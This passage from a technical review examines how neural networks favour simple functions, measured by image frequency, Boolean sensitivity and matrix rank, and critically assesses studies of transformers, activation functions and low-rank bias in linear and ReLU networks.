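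Fridovich-Keil and colleagues varied image frequency while holding function frequency constant. They made the label noise oscillate at a fixed rate along one pattern in image space and changed only how fine the pattern was. The networks fitted the noise most readily along coarse patterns. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues list several possible causes, including the convolutional architecture and the fact that natural images differ mostly in coarse detail. The preference for low image frequencies could therefore come from the data rather than from a general preference for coarse detail.

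Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) give evidence in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* that the data can reverse this preference. They generated 32 × 32 pixel images in four classes and divided the image frequencies into four bands. One class contained detail from a single band, and the others contained detail from several. The single band ranged from the lowest to the highest across four versions of the dataset. The image classifier ResNet18 learned the single-band class first in every version, even when that class contained only the finest detail.

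Wang and colleagues contrast regression, the task of predicting a number, where networks learn low frequencies first, with classification, where they learn the most distinctive frequencies first. But the earlier regression results concern function frequency, while theirs concern image frequency. Rahaman and colleagues, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found a bias toward low function frequency in classifiers too. The two sets of results are compatible because a network can use a slowly varying function to recognise a class by its fine texture.

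Wang and colleagues looked for "frequency shortcuts" in photographs, small sets of image frequencies that suffice for a network to name a class. For each class, they removed each frequency in turn and kept only the 5% whose removal raised the loss most. With only the zebra frequencies, ResNet18 recognised 80% of zebras, but it also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras, up from 0.2% with the full images. The zebra shortcut consists of texture. Another network, trained on images with altered textures, had a shortcut for Siamese cats that Wang and colleagues attribute to shape. With only those frequencies, it recognised 98% of the Siamese cats but also labelled 55% of the other images as Siamese cats.

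*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* also measures image frequency, although it starts from a definition of complexity for functions. It examines CLIP models, which match pictures to captions. The method splits two pictures into coarse, medium and fine detail, gradually adds a blend of one kind of detail to the first picture, and records how much the model's output changes. Simplicity bias is measured as the response to coarse detail divided by the response to fine detail. Making the activation function of a ResNet-50 smoother raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 after further training on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of the change came from a weaker response to fine detail.

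The study justifies the measure by arguing that a model needs rapidly varying functions to use fine detail. This is partly right, because fine detail makes up only a small part of the difference between natural images, so a function that depends on it must respond steeply to small changes in the pixels. But a steep function does not have to oscillate, and the checkerboard function would score as complex on this measure even though it is linear. So the ratio is evidence about which detail a model responds to, and only indirect evidence about function frequency.

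### Untrained networks

If fast waves need finely tuned weights, as Rahaman and colleagues infer, then networks with random weights should compute slowly varying functions. *Neural Redshift* reports a direct test. The experimenters gave random weights to networks with two inputs and recorded the output at each point of a 64 × 64 grid. They scored the result in three ways:

- The Fourier score is the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave.
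- The polynomial score replaces the waves with polynomials and averages their degrees in the same way.
- The compression score is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the grid values after rounding them to ten levels.

The three scores correlated closely across the networks. This supports treating them as interchangeable for functions that random networks compute, but doesn't show that they would match on every function. For example, a pattern of fine, regular stripes has a high average frequency but compresses well because it repeats. Random networks rarely produce such patterns, so the experiment hardly tests cases where the scores should differ.

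Activation functions differed sharply in how they responded to larger weights and to additional layers:

| Activation | Effect of larger weights or more layers on complexity |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Complexity stays low |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smooth relatives of ReLU) | Complexity rises slightly |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine | Complexity rises steeply |

This is partly because activation functions respond differently when their inputs are scaled. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by ten multiplies its output by ten and leaves the shape of the response unchanged. The same scaling turns the gentle slope of tanh, an S-shaped curve, into something close to a step, and makes a sine unit complete ten times as many cycles over the same range.

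Other components also shifted the bias. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard spread, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation. Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity, and the number of units per layer had no effect. A network built from fixed sine waves of all frequencies produced something like white noise when its weights were random. Gradient descent could train this network, but the result was practically useless on new data. A bias toward slow functions is therefore common in standard architectures, but neural networks can be built without it.

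*Neural Redshift* links these starting biases to trained networks through tasks related to parity. Each input was a list of whole numbers, and its label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label change more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training examples for all three divisors but gave correct answers on new examples only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activations solved all three tasks when the experimenters multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for targets that varied faster. Not every activation worked, so matching the complexity of the target was not enough.

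The same constant changed which feature a network used. In one experiment, networks predicted a number from a picture that joined a handwritten digit to a uniform grey band. Both the digit and the band indicated the number, but the band was random in 3% of the training pictures. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units and a small constant, the networks relied on the band. Their accuracy on the digit was highest with an intermediate constant and fell with a larger one. This links the networks' reliance on a feature to a bias that was measurable before training. It can't show that frequency is the notion of simplicity responsible, because the experimenters scored these networks by compressibility. The Fourier score would have required a full grid over the pixels, which would have been too large.

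The starting function seems to matter less than the architecture. When the experimenters started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased toward simple functions, the trained network did not stay complex. Similarly, Shah and colleagues found that networks that started with slab-trained weights went back to the linear feature.

### Learning a weaker bias

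Because the activation function has so much influence, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) searched for activations that suit particular tasks. Each activation was represented as about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation, and an outer loop then adjusted the activation to lower the error on held-out data. Each round used new random weights and a new split of the data. The search optimized only for accuracy, so any change in complexity was a by-product.

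The search barely improved on ReLU for image classification. When it started from ReLU, it found a curve close to GELU, which many networks already use. When it started from zero, it found wave-like activations that looked nothing like ReLU but worked about as well as it did.

The results changed when Teney and colleagues trained networks on the same images to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a handwritten seven. On this regression task, networks with learned activations were clearly more accurate than ReLU networks and computed more complex functions. Accuracy rose with complexity for regression but not for classification. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets and was low for some. Spectral bias thus helps when the target varies slowly but can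 hurt when small changes in the input should change the answer abruptly.

Teney and colleagues measured complexity by total variation, the sum of all the rises and falls in the output along a straight line between two training examples. They report that it correlates closely with a Fourier score. But total variation also grows with the size of the output, so one cycle of a wave with a height of ten has the same total variation as ten cycles with a height of one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* raises this objection and gives a case where the choice of measure affects the result. As the activations in the ResNet-50 became smoother, the ratio based on image frequency rose by half, indicating a stronger simplicity bias, while the score based on total variation stayed between 0.31 and 0.32.

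Even where total variation is a reasonable proxy for frequency, it doesn't capture every effect of the activation function. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same complexity.

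## Is a simple function one that ignores small input changes?

On strings of bits, a function that ignores most small input changes also varies slowly, because its average sensitivity equals its average frequency. Sensitivity is easier to estimate than frequency, since it only requires changing an input and checking whether the output changes. Researchers have used it mainly to study transformers, which tend to learn less sensitive functions than older recurrent networks do. The evidence for this tendency is strong on bits but less consistent on text. Average sensitivity alone does not predict which functions a transformer can learn.

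### Counting the flips that matter

The sensitivity of a function at one input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. For the majority function on seven bits, the sensitivity at 1111000 is 4, because flipping any of the four ones changes the output and flipping a zero does not. At 1111111 the sensitivity is 0, because no single flip changes the output. Average sensitivity is the mean of these counts over all inputs, and maximum and minimum sensitivity are the largest and smallest counts.

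| Function on seven bits | Average | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | about 2.19 | 4 | 0 |
| Random function | about 3.5 | almost always 6 or 7 | almost always 0 or 1 |
| Parity | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Researchers often divide the average sensitivity by the number of bits to compare functions on strings of different lengths. This normalised sensitivity is the chance that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. It is 1 for parity and about 1/2 for a random function, whatever the length.

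A function can have low average sensitivity and still be very sensitive at a few inputs. The function that returns 1 only when all seven bits are ones has a sensitivity of 7 at that input, 1 at each of its seven neighbours and 0 everywhere else. Its average sensitivity is 14/128, or about 0.11, which is far below that of first-bit, but its maximum sensitivity equals that of parity. Any function that returns the same answer for almost all inputs has a low average sensitivity.

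### Why average sensitivity is average frequency

With ones written as +1 and zeros as −1, the parity wave for a set S of bits is the product of those bits, χ_S(x), and every function is a weighted sum of such waves:

f(x) = Σ c_S χ_S(x)

Here the Fourier coefficient c_S is the wave's strength, and |S|, the number of bits in S, is its frequency. The identity is

average sensitivity = Σ |S| c_S²

It follows in four steps:

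1. Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every wave whose set contains i and leaves the other waves alone. The output before the flip minus the output after it is therefore 2 Σ c_S χ_S(x), summed over the sets that contain i.
2. This difference is +2 or −2 if the flip changes the output, and 0 if it does not. A quarter of its square is then 1 or 0.
3. Average that quarter of the square over all inputs. The product of two different waves averages to zero, and the square of any wave is 1, so only Σ c_S² over the sets containing i remains. This is the share of inputs at which flipping bit i matters.
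4. Add up these shares for all the bits. The total is the average sensitivity, and each c_S² appears in it once for every bit in S, which is |S| times.

We can check this with two-bit AND, which returns 1 only for the input 11. In the +1 and −1 notation, the function is −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂, so every squared coefficient is ¼. The frequencies are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the right-hand side is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. Counting the single-bit flips that change the output gives a sensitivity of 2 at 11, 1 at 10, 1 at 01 and 0 at 00, which also averages to 1.

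The squared coefficients of any such function add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the frequencies. For functions on bits, "low average sensitivity" and "low function frequency" therefore mean the same thing, provided that the sensitivity average weights all inputs equally.

Maximum sensitivity constrains the fastest wave in the function, whose frequency is called the degree. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, cite a theorem that Huang proved in 2019:

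maximum sensitivity ≥ √degree

If a function has a maximum sensitivity of 2, no term in its Fourier expansion involves more than four bits, however long the input is. A low average sensitivity gives no such guarantee. The function that returns 1 only when all seven input bits are 1 has an average sensitivity of 0.11, but it has degree 7, meaning that its expansion includes a term involving all seven bits.

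### Transformers against recurrent networks

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They first estimated the normalised sensitivity of both kinds of network with random weights, mostly on strings of 20 bits. With weights drawn evenly between −10 and 10, the transformers' sensitivities clustered near zero. The LSTMs' were much higher, though still below 1/2, the typical value for a random function. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners use, both kinds had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. The gap between the architectures was therefore widest at weights far larger than those normally used to start training.

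They also looked for parity among random networks on five-bit strings. There are 2^32 functions of five bits, so a function picked at random has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being parity. About one in 30,000 of the 10 million small LSTMs sampled computed parity, so parity is heavily over-represented among them. None of the 10 million transformers did, but this result is less informative because 10 million functions picked at random would almost certainly not include parity either.

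Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both architectures on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until they made no errors. There are about a trillion such strings, so almost certainly no two training examples differ by a single bit, and the labels hardly constrain how sensitive the network's function must be. Both architectures' functions became more sensitive during training, but the transformers ended with much less sensitive ones. This is better evidence of a bias in trained transformers than the results from random weights, because both architectures fitted the same data.

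Transformers and LSTMs also differed in which rules they could learn. LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits, which transformers struggled to learn. When the label was the parity of only four of the 40 bits, the transformers gave correct answers on new strings, even with 5% to 20% of the training labels flipped. The LSTMs fitted every training label but did no better than chance on new strings.

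Bhattamishra and colleagues reject low-sensitivity bias as a direct explanation for the transformers' success on parity over four bits, which has an average sensitivity of only 4. A comparison across studies supports their caution. They could not get transformers to generalise well on parity over five of 100 bits, which has an average sensitivity of 5. Majority on 100 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, yet every transformer that Kövér and colleagues trained on it learned it perfectly. The training set-ups differed, but this is the opposite of what we would expect from average sensitivity alone. A likely reason is that each bit alone gives some evidence about the majority, whereas four of the five relevant bits together give none about their parity.

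### Small changes to pictures and sentences

A picture or a sentence has no bits to flip one at a time, so researchers must choose what counts as a small change. Bhattamishra and colleagues tried three measures on text:

- Replace each word in turn with ten random words and count how often the predicted label changes.
- Make the same replacements and measure how far the predicted probabilities move.
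- Add random noise to the numbers that represent each word and count the label changes.

They trained both architectures on two collections of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. Sensitivity rose during training on all three measures, as it had when the inputs were bits. But the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs, which the paper reports among its limitations.

Vasudeva and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2024 as *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, object to random replacement because a random word may be nothing like the original, so the change may not be small. They instead add a little noise to one part of the input at a time, either an image patch or the representation of a piece of a word, and record how often the predicted label changes. On image tasks, transformers were less sensitive by this measure than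 fully connected and convolutional networks. On language tasks, they were less sensitive than LSTMs, which responded more to recent words than to earlier ones.

The two studies disagree about text. The choice between replacing words and adding noise does not fully explain the disagreement, because Bhattamishra and colleagues also tried noise, though a large amount of it. Noise strength, the tasks or the models could all matter. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that the gap between architectures shrank when they disturbed the whole input instead of one patch. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity has notable drawbacks and proposes noise stability instead. In the theory of Boolean functions, noise stability measures how well the output is preserved when every bit has some chance of changing. The identity between sensitivity and frequency does not carry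 over to any of the measures for text and images, since they sample the surroundings of real examples and not the whole input space.

Vasudeva and colleagues also tried to separate low sensitivity from a preference for rules that use few distinct symbols. They trained a network with a single attention layer on sequences that carried two clues to the label. One was a special symbol for each class, and the other was a vote among many common symbols, some of which pointed to the wrong class. In one dataset, the special symbol appeared three times and the correct class won the vote by one, so changing a single symbol could overturn only the vote. In the other, the special symbol appeared once and the correct class won the vote by seven, so changing a single symbol could remove only the special symbol. The network used the special symbol in the first dataset and the vote in the second. It therefore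 used the less sensitive rule both times, even though that rule drew on more symbols in the second dataset. But the less sensitive clue also had the larger surplus of symbols pointing to the right label (three versus one in the first dataset, seven versus one in the second), which may have made gradient descent push the network more strongly toward it from the start.

When Vasudeva and colleagues made image networks less sensitive by adding noise during training, the networks performed better on corrupted photographs. In a modular addition task, where accuracy on new examples jumps long after the training error has levelled off, sensitivity fell while the training loss stayed flat, so sensitivity does not increase at every stage of training.

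### Why sensitive functions are fragile in transformers

A transformer combines information from different positions by attention, which takes a weighted average over all input positions. If the weights are roughly equal, each of n bits contributes about 1/n of the average, so flipping one bit hardly changes it. But flipping any bit reverses the parity, so a transformer must magnify these small differences to compute it.

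Layer normalisation divides the numbers at each position by their spread, so it turns a tiny difference into a large one when the spread is close to zero. Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that transformers can represent parity in this way, but could not find such a solution by training.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connect these facts. Let B be the total magnification by layer normalisation, C a constant that depends on the size of the weights, and H the number of attention averages that each layer computes in parallel. They prove that the average of B² over all inputs satisfies

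C × average of B² ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n

For parity, the average sensitivity is n, so the right-hand side of the bound grows roughly like √n. Either the weights or the magnification must therefore keep growing as the strings get longer. For first-bit and majority, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero, so the bound doesn't require either one to grow.

Strong magnification makes a network fragile, meaning that small changes to its weights can change its output a lot. Hahn and Rofin measure this by moving the weights a tiny distance in a random direction and taking the average squared change in the output. For networks that are wide enough for their depth, they prove that this change is at least about (average sensitivity)/n on long enough inputs, however small the move. With outputs of +1 and −1, the bound for parity is about 1, the same as if every output became zero.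 In their experiments, networks trained on longer strings became steadily more fragile for parity but not for majority. Similarly, Vasudeva and colleagues found that training image networks for lower sensitivity led to solutions that tolerated larger changes to the weights.

Hahn and Rofin argue that this fragility explains why training rarely finds parity and why solutions for short strings fail on longer ones. Their proof covers the solutions themselves, not the path gradient descent takes, so it does not establish the claim about training. The claim is plausible because the difficulty disappears when the network is allowed to write down intermediate results. Each step can then update a running parity with one new bit, so no single step has to be sensitive to the whole string.

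### First-bit should be unlearnable, yet transformers learn it

Kövér and colleagues ask how much of the space of possible weights each function occupies. Instead of the average, they use the sensitivity profile, which records how many strings have sensitivity 0, how many have sensitivity 1, and so on. For a transformer with L layers and D numbers per position, they prove that random weights almost surely give a function with at least

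N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0, once the length N is large enough. The settings that produce extreme magnification fill only a small volume of weight space. Outside that volume, the effect of flipping any one bit shrinks as the string grows, until it is too small to change the answer.

Random transformers have much lower sensitivity than most functions. In a function chosen by coin tosses, a given string has sensitivity 0 only if all N of its neighbours share its label, which has probability 2^(−N). There are 2^N strings, so the expected number with sensitivity 0 is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. A random transformer has such strings with probability 1 on long inputs, and their number grows with input length. At length 100, most strings in a random function have a sensitivity near 50, while in experiments the vast majority of strings in random transformers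 had a sensitivity at or near 0.

Every input to first-bit has a sensitivity of exactly 1, because flipping the first bit always changes the output and flipping any other bit never does. Since no string has sensitivity 0, the theorem also implies that the weights that compute first-bit at every length occupy zero volume, as do those for parity. Kövér and colleagues call both functions "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs. Yet when they trained transformers on 10,000 strings of length 100, every model learned first-bit perfectly, while the models trained on parity failed.

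The explanation lies in the phrase "long enough". To compute first-bit, attention must concentrate on the first position. If that position's attention score exceeds every other score by a, its share of the average is

e^a / (e^a + n − 1)

With a = 3, the share is about 51% for 20 bits but only 2% for 1,000. To keep the share at one half, a must grow like the logarithm of the length, reaching about 4.6 for 100 bits and 6.9 for 1,000. A network trained at length 100 can easily learn a lead of 4.6. Kövér and colleagues instead fix a limit on the weights and let the strings grow without end, so any fixed lead eventually becomes too small. Hahn and Rofin's bound allows larger scores in the first layer as the strings get longer, which is why first-bit looks easy in their analysis.

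Strings of length 100 can be far too short for the guarantee to apply. For a network with four layers and 256 numbers per position, which is within the range that Kövér and colleagues tested, a rough calculation with the formula gives about 10^54 strings of sensitivity 0 at length 100, but only about 10^30 strings of that length exist. The guarantee cannot apply to a network of this size until the strings are about 200 bits long, and they may need to be much longer.

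The definition of success is also stricter than ordinary accuracy. The output must clear the decision threshold by a fixed margin at every input length, so a network that gives the right answer with confidence that shrinks as inputs get longer eventually counts as failing.

Calling first-bit "unlearnable" is therefore misleading in practice. The theorem means that almost no fixed setting of the weights computes first-bit with a fixed margin at all lengths. It also assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact spread. Real networks add a small constant to prevent division by zero, and Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, every fixed setting fails on every non-constant function once the strings are long enough. Majority then fails along with first-bit and parity, so the result cannot explain why transformers learn first-bit and majority but not parity at length 100.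 Average sensitivity separates the three correctly, at 1 for first-bit, about 8 for majority and 100 for parity.

Kövér and colleagues also suggest that training is very unlikely to produce a function that has almost no volume at the start of training. They cite work that treats training as approximately a random draw from the weights that fit the data. But gradient descent does not draw weights at random from that set, and in principle it can converge on a set of zero volume.

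### When the bias prevents learning

Low sensitivity protects a trained network against noise in its inputs. If each bit flips with probability p, the error rate rises by at most p times the average sensitivity. With 5% noise, the error rate for first-bit rises by at most five percentage points. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse situation, in which the network trains on noisy inputs and must later answer correctly on clean ones.

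Training on noisy inputs can teach a network the wrong function. Suppose the true function is two-bit AND and the labels come from the clean inputs, but each bit the network receives has been flipped with probability 0.3. When the network receives 11, the clean input was 11 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the best guess is 0, as it is for the other three inputs. The most accurate rule for the noisy data is therefore a constant, with sensitivity 0, while AND has an average sensitivity of 1. A network that learns the noisy data as well as possible will get 11 wrong on clean data.

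Under noise, the best predictor of a function is usually a simpler rule, because averaging over the possible flips multiplies each Fourier coefficient c_S by (1 − 2p)^|S|, which weakens fast waves more than slow ones. Parity and majority on an odd number of bits are exceptions, since each is its own best predictor. This holds for parity because it consists of a single wave, and weakening that wave never changes its sign.

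Transformers did well on these exceptions. Peters and colleagues trained each architecture 300 times on majorities of three or five bits within longer strings. At modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best LSTM and came close to the highest possible accuracy. But when the label was a random function of a few bits, transformers usually failed on clean inputs while reaching nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy ones. They failed most often when the best rule for the noisy data was less sensitive than the true rule. LSTMs also failed, but from overfitting the training data.

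Any learner that fits the noisy data well would share part of this failure, as the AND example shows, so that part can occur without a simplicity bias. The bias matters most when the true rule and a simpler one predict the noisy data about equally well. Peters and colleagues constructed such cases, and the transformers learned the wrong rule. Adding a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions fixed this. The explanation doesn't easily account for that result, because one would expect such a penalty to help only when the true rule is less sensitive than the wrong one.

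## Is a simple solution one of low rank?

Rank is a property of a matrix, while piece count, function frequency and sensitivity measure a feature or a function. Researchers have applied rank to four things: a weight matrix, the overall map of a linear network, the network's internal representation of a dataset, and the part of the input that the output depends on. The evidence for a low-rank bias is strongest in linear networks, where the function is itself a matrix. In nonlinear networks, low-rank weights or representations don't guarantee a simple function, and the output can depend on few input directions even when the weights aren't low-rank.

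### Rank and effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which measure the strengths of its main directions. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, use a 2 × 2 matrix with x and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. Its two singular values multiply to 1 for every x, so neither is zero and the rank is always 2. But when x is large, one singular value is far larger than the other.

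Effective rank captures this. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p_i, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is k. If one is much larger than the others, the result is close to 1.

| x | Singular values | Their sum | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
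| 3 | 3.30 and 0.30 | 3.61 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. Like any norm, it measures the size of the matrix. In this family of matrices, the effective rank falls as the nuclear norm rises.

### What the function settles and what it leaves open

A network with a single ReLU unit that reads the first bit computes first-bit. Adding six more hidden units, each reading one of the other bits and having an output weight of zero, leaves the function unchanged. But it raises the rank of both the first weight matrix and the hidden representation of the 128 inputs from 1 to 7.

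| What has low rank | Does the function determine it? | First-bit with one unit | First-bit with seven units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight matrix (here the first layer) | No | 1 | 7 |
| The representation of a dataset | No | 1 | 7 |
| The input subspace the output depends on | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The overall map of a linear network | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |

If the first weight matrix has rank k, the network's output depends on at most k directions of the input. The converse is false, as the seven-unit network shows.

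### The overall map of a linear network

A linear network has no activation step, so its layers multiply together into a single matrix. Researchers usually study it on matrix completion, the task of filling in a partly observed matrix. The observed entries are the training data and the missing entries are the test data. Many matrices fit the observed entries, so the task shows which of them gradient descent reaches. Gunasekar and colleagues found that gradient descent tends to reach low-rank solutions from small starting weights, even when the layers are wide enough to produce any rank. They conjectured that it finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

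Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived how the singular values of the product move during training. They assume infinitely small steps and "balanced" starting weights, which means that neighbouring layers have matching singular values. For N layers, each singular value σ then changes at the rate

dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) g

where g is the strength with which the loss pulls on that direction. With one layer, the size of σ makes no difference. With two layers, a singular value ten times as large as another grows ten times as fast under the same pull, and with three layers about 22 times as fast. The few directions that get ahead can fit the data while the rest are still close to zero, so the rank rises in steps and may stop early.

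Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When they revealed many entries, networks of every depth recovered the matrix, as did nuclear norm minimisation. With fewer entries, the networks found solutions with a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm than minimisation did. This effect was stronger with three layers than with two, and a fourth layer made no visible difference. Earlier experiments had seemed to support the nuclear norm conjecture partly because low norm and low rank coincide when there is plenty of data.

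Razin and Cohen use a small matrix with three known entries and one missing entry, x, to show that low norm and low rank can conflict completely. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, and minimizing any other norm also keeps x within some limit, but the effective rank approaches its minimum as x goes to infinity. They prove that if the network's starting matrix has a positive determinant, x grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, so every norm goes to infinity while the effective rank falls toward 1.

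This follows from the growth rate above. With two or more layers, a singular value changes more slowly as it nears zero and never crosses it, so the determinant keeps its sign. If the matrix has entries a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant ad − bc must stay positive while training pushes b and c toward 1 and d toward 0. Once d has fallen to 0.01, a must be larger than about 100.

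A random initialisation has a positive determinant half the time, and the theorem doesn't cover the other half. If the given zero is replaced by a small nonzero number, the guaranteed growth is finite. The example is enough to show that gradient descent does not always minimise a norm. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent tends toward low-rank solutions, because the fixed sign of the determinant prevents x from settling at a moderate value.

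In all these results, the matrix with low rank is the function the network computes. If the starting weights are balanced, each layer's weight matrix ends up with the same rank as that matrix. Razin and Cohen also found a tendency toward low rank when they replaced matrices with tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions). The tensor version corresponds to a certain kind of nonlinear network. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) adds a theoretical account of this tendency. Neither result covers ordinary ReLU networks.

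### The representation inside the network

For ReLU networks, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, measured the representation instead. They took the last hidden layer's activations for a set of inputs, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of inputs, and found the effective rank of the resulting matrix. The score is low if the network maps all inputs to nearly the same direction. They leave out the exponential in the formula, so a score of 2 corresponds to about seven directions.

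Huh and colleagues first drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks with 1 to 16 layers of 32 units. Effective rank tended to be lower in deeper networks, with or without ReLU. In the linear case, this happens because uneven stretching compounds from layer to layer. If every layer doubled one direction and left another alone, the first would be stretched 1,024 times as much as the second after ten layers. They also prove that, in the limit of infinite width, the effective rank of a product of random matrices never rises as layers are added.

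ReLU networks of different depths all reached zero training error on the same task, but the deeper ones still had representations of lower effective rank after training. Networks with four or eight layers did best on new data. In linear networks, the effective rank also fell with depth under five different optimisers and when the experimenters picked the best of 100,000 random draws. This suggests that the layered structure, not gradient descent, causes the bias. Different starting weights do not explain it either, because shallow linear networks that started with the low-rank weights typical of a 32-layer network still ended at a higher rank than deep ones.

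Depth can also prevent a good fit. Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reproduce linear maps of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks succeeded, while deep ones kept a training error that grew with the rank of the map. They read this as a sign of a bias toward low rank, but acknowledge that the optimiser may have failed.

They make no claim about the simplicity of the function, with good reason. They found that effective rank fell with depth in trained networks for seven kinds of activation, including tanh and sine. Yet *Neural Redshift* found that adding layers to untrained tanh and sine networks makes their functions much more complex. The comparison is loose because only the first set of networks was trained, but it does not support treating a low-rank representation as a sign of a slowly varying function.

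Huh and colleagues also tried to use the bias to improve image classifiers. They replaced each linear layer with a product of several matrices, which doesn't change the set of functions the network can compute. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best version raised accuracy from 57.0% to 63.5%. The gain on ImageNet shrank as networks got deeper, and with 34 layers the change lowered accuracy. Penalizing effective rank directly gave only 57.2% on CIFAR-100, so lower rank alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

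### The input directions that matter

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* turns low rank into a definition of simplicity bias. Split every input into its part within some subspace and the remainder. A network shows the bias if three conditions hold:

- The subspace has far fewer dimensions than the input.
- Replacing an input's remainder with that of another example hardly changes the output.
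- A separate network trained only on the remainders is accurate.

This is the scrambling test from Shah and colleagues' experiments, applied to directions found in the trained network instead of features an experimenter built in. It depends only on the function the network computes. It doesn't measure how complicated that function is along the chosen directions, so parity, which depends only on the number of ones in the input, has rank one.

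The main theorem covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer in the "rich" regime, where the weights move far from their starting values. The features must be independent of each other within each class. Only one coordinate, x₁, is linearly separable: it is at least γ for positive examples and at most −γ for negative ones. If training converges, and some technical conditions hold, the infinitely many hidden units collapse into two kinds, and the output is proportional to

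ReLU(1 + γx₁) − ReLU(1 − γx₁)

Both the function and the first weight matrix then have rank one.

The theorem requires γ to be at least 1, which puts a gap of at least 2 between the classes on the linear coordinate. On every other coordinate, negative examples can take the value 0 and positive ones the values −1 and 1, so the gap is at most 1. Since training in this regime maximises the margin, the network may rely on the linear coordinate because its classes are further apart as well as because its boundary is straight.

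The paper proves a narrower result for the "lazy" regime, in which the neural tangent kernel stays fixed. The result applies to a dataset of isolated points where γ is at least 7. The predicted label depends only on the linear coordinate, but the first weight matrix keeps the high rank of its random starting values. Networks trained in the two regimes therefore depend on the input in similar ways but have very different weights.

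Experiments showed the same contrast between the rich and lazy regimes. Only a small network with 100 hidden units was trained, and its inputs were 2,048 features from an image network already trained on ImageNet. In the rich regime, the effective rank of the first layer fell sharply, and the layer's top singular directions supplied the subspace. In the lazy regime, the rank stayed high, and the experimenters had to search for a suitable subspace. The table includes results for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and for a two-class version of it.

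| Task and regime | Directions in the subspace | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with the remainder replaced | Accuracy with the subspace part replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, rich | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Two classes, lazy | 1 | 92.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Ten classes, rich | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Ten classes, lazy | 15 | 80.0% | 68.3% | 11.9% |

Replacing the remainder left most predicted labels unchanged but changed the raw outputs by 29% to 56%, so the second condition holds only loosely. The number of directions is also less surprising given that a linear classifier depends on one direction for two classes and at most ten for ten outputs. The networks used about as many, and they started from features that a much larger network had already computed.

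### A rank for nonlinear functions

*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) considers two definitions of rank for nonlinear functions. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can be computed in two stages with only k numbers passed between them. The Jacobian rank counts the independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly, taking the largest count over all inputs. It is never larger than the bottleneck rank.

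Jacot connects both to the size of the weights. Let R(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of L layers can compute f. Then, as L grows,

Jacobian rank ≤ limit of R(f)/L ≤ bottleneck rank

The upper bound comes from constructing a network whose first few layers compress the input to k numbers, whose last few layers turn these into the output, and whose middle layers just copy them. Copying k numbers takes k weights of size 1, so each middle layer adds k to the sum. In a very deep network, these layers account for most of the total. Because R(f) is the smallest sum among all choices of weights that produce f, this is a result about functions, even though the sum is computed from the weights.

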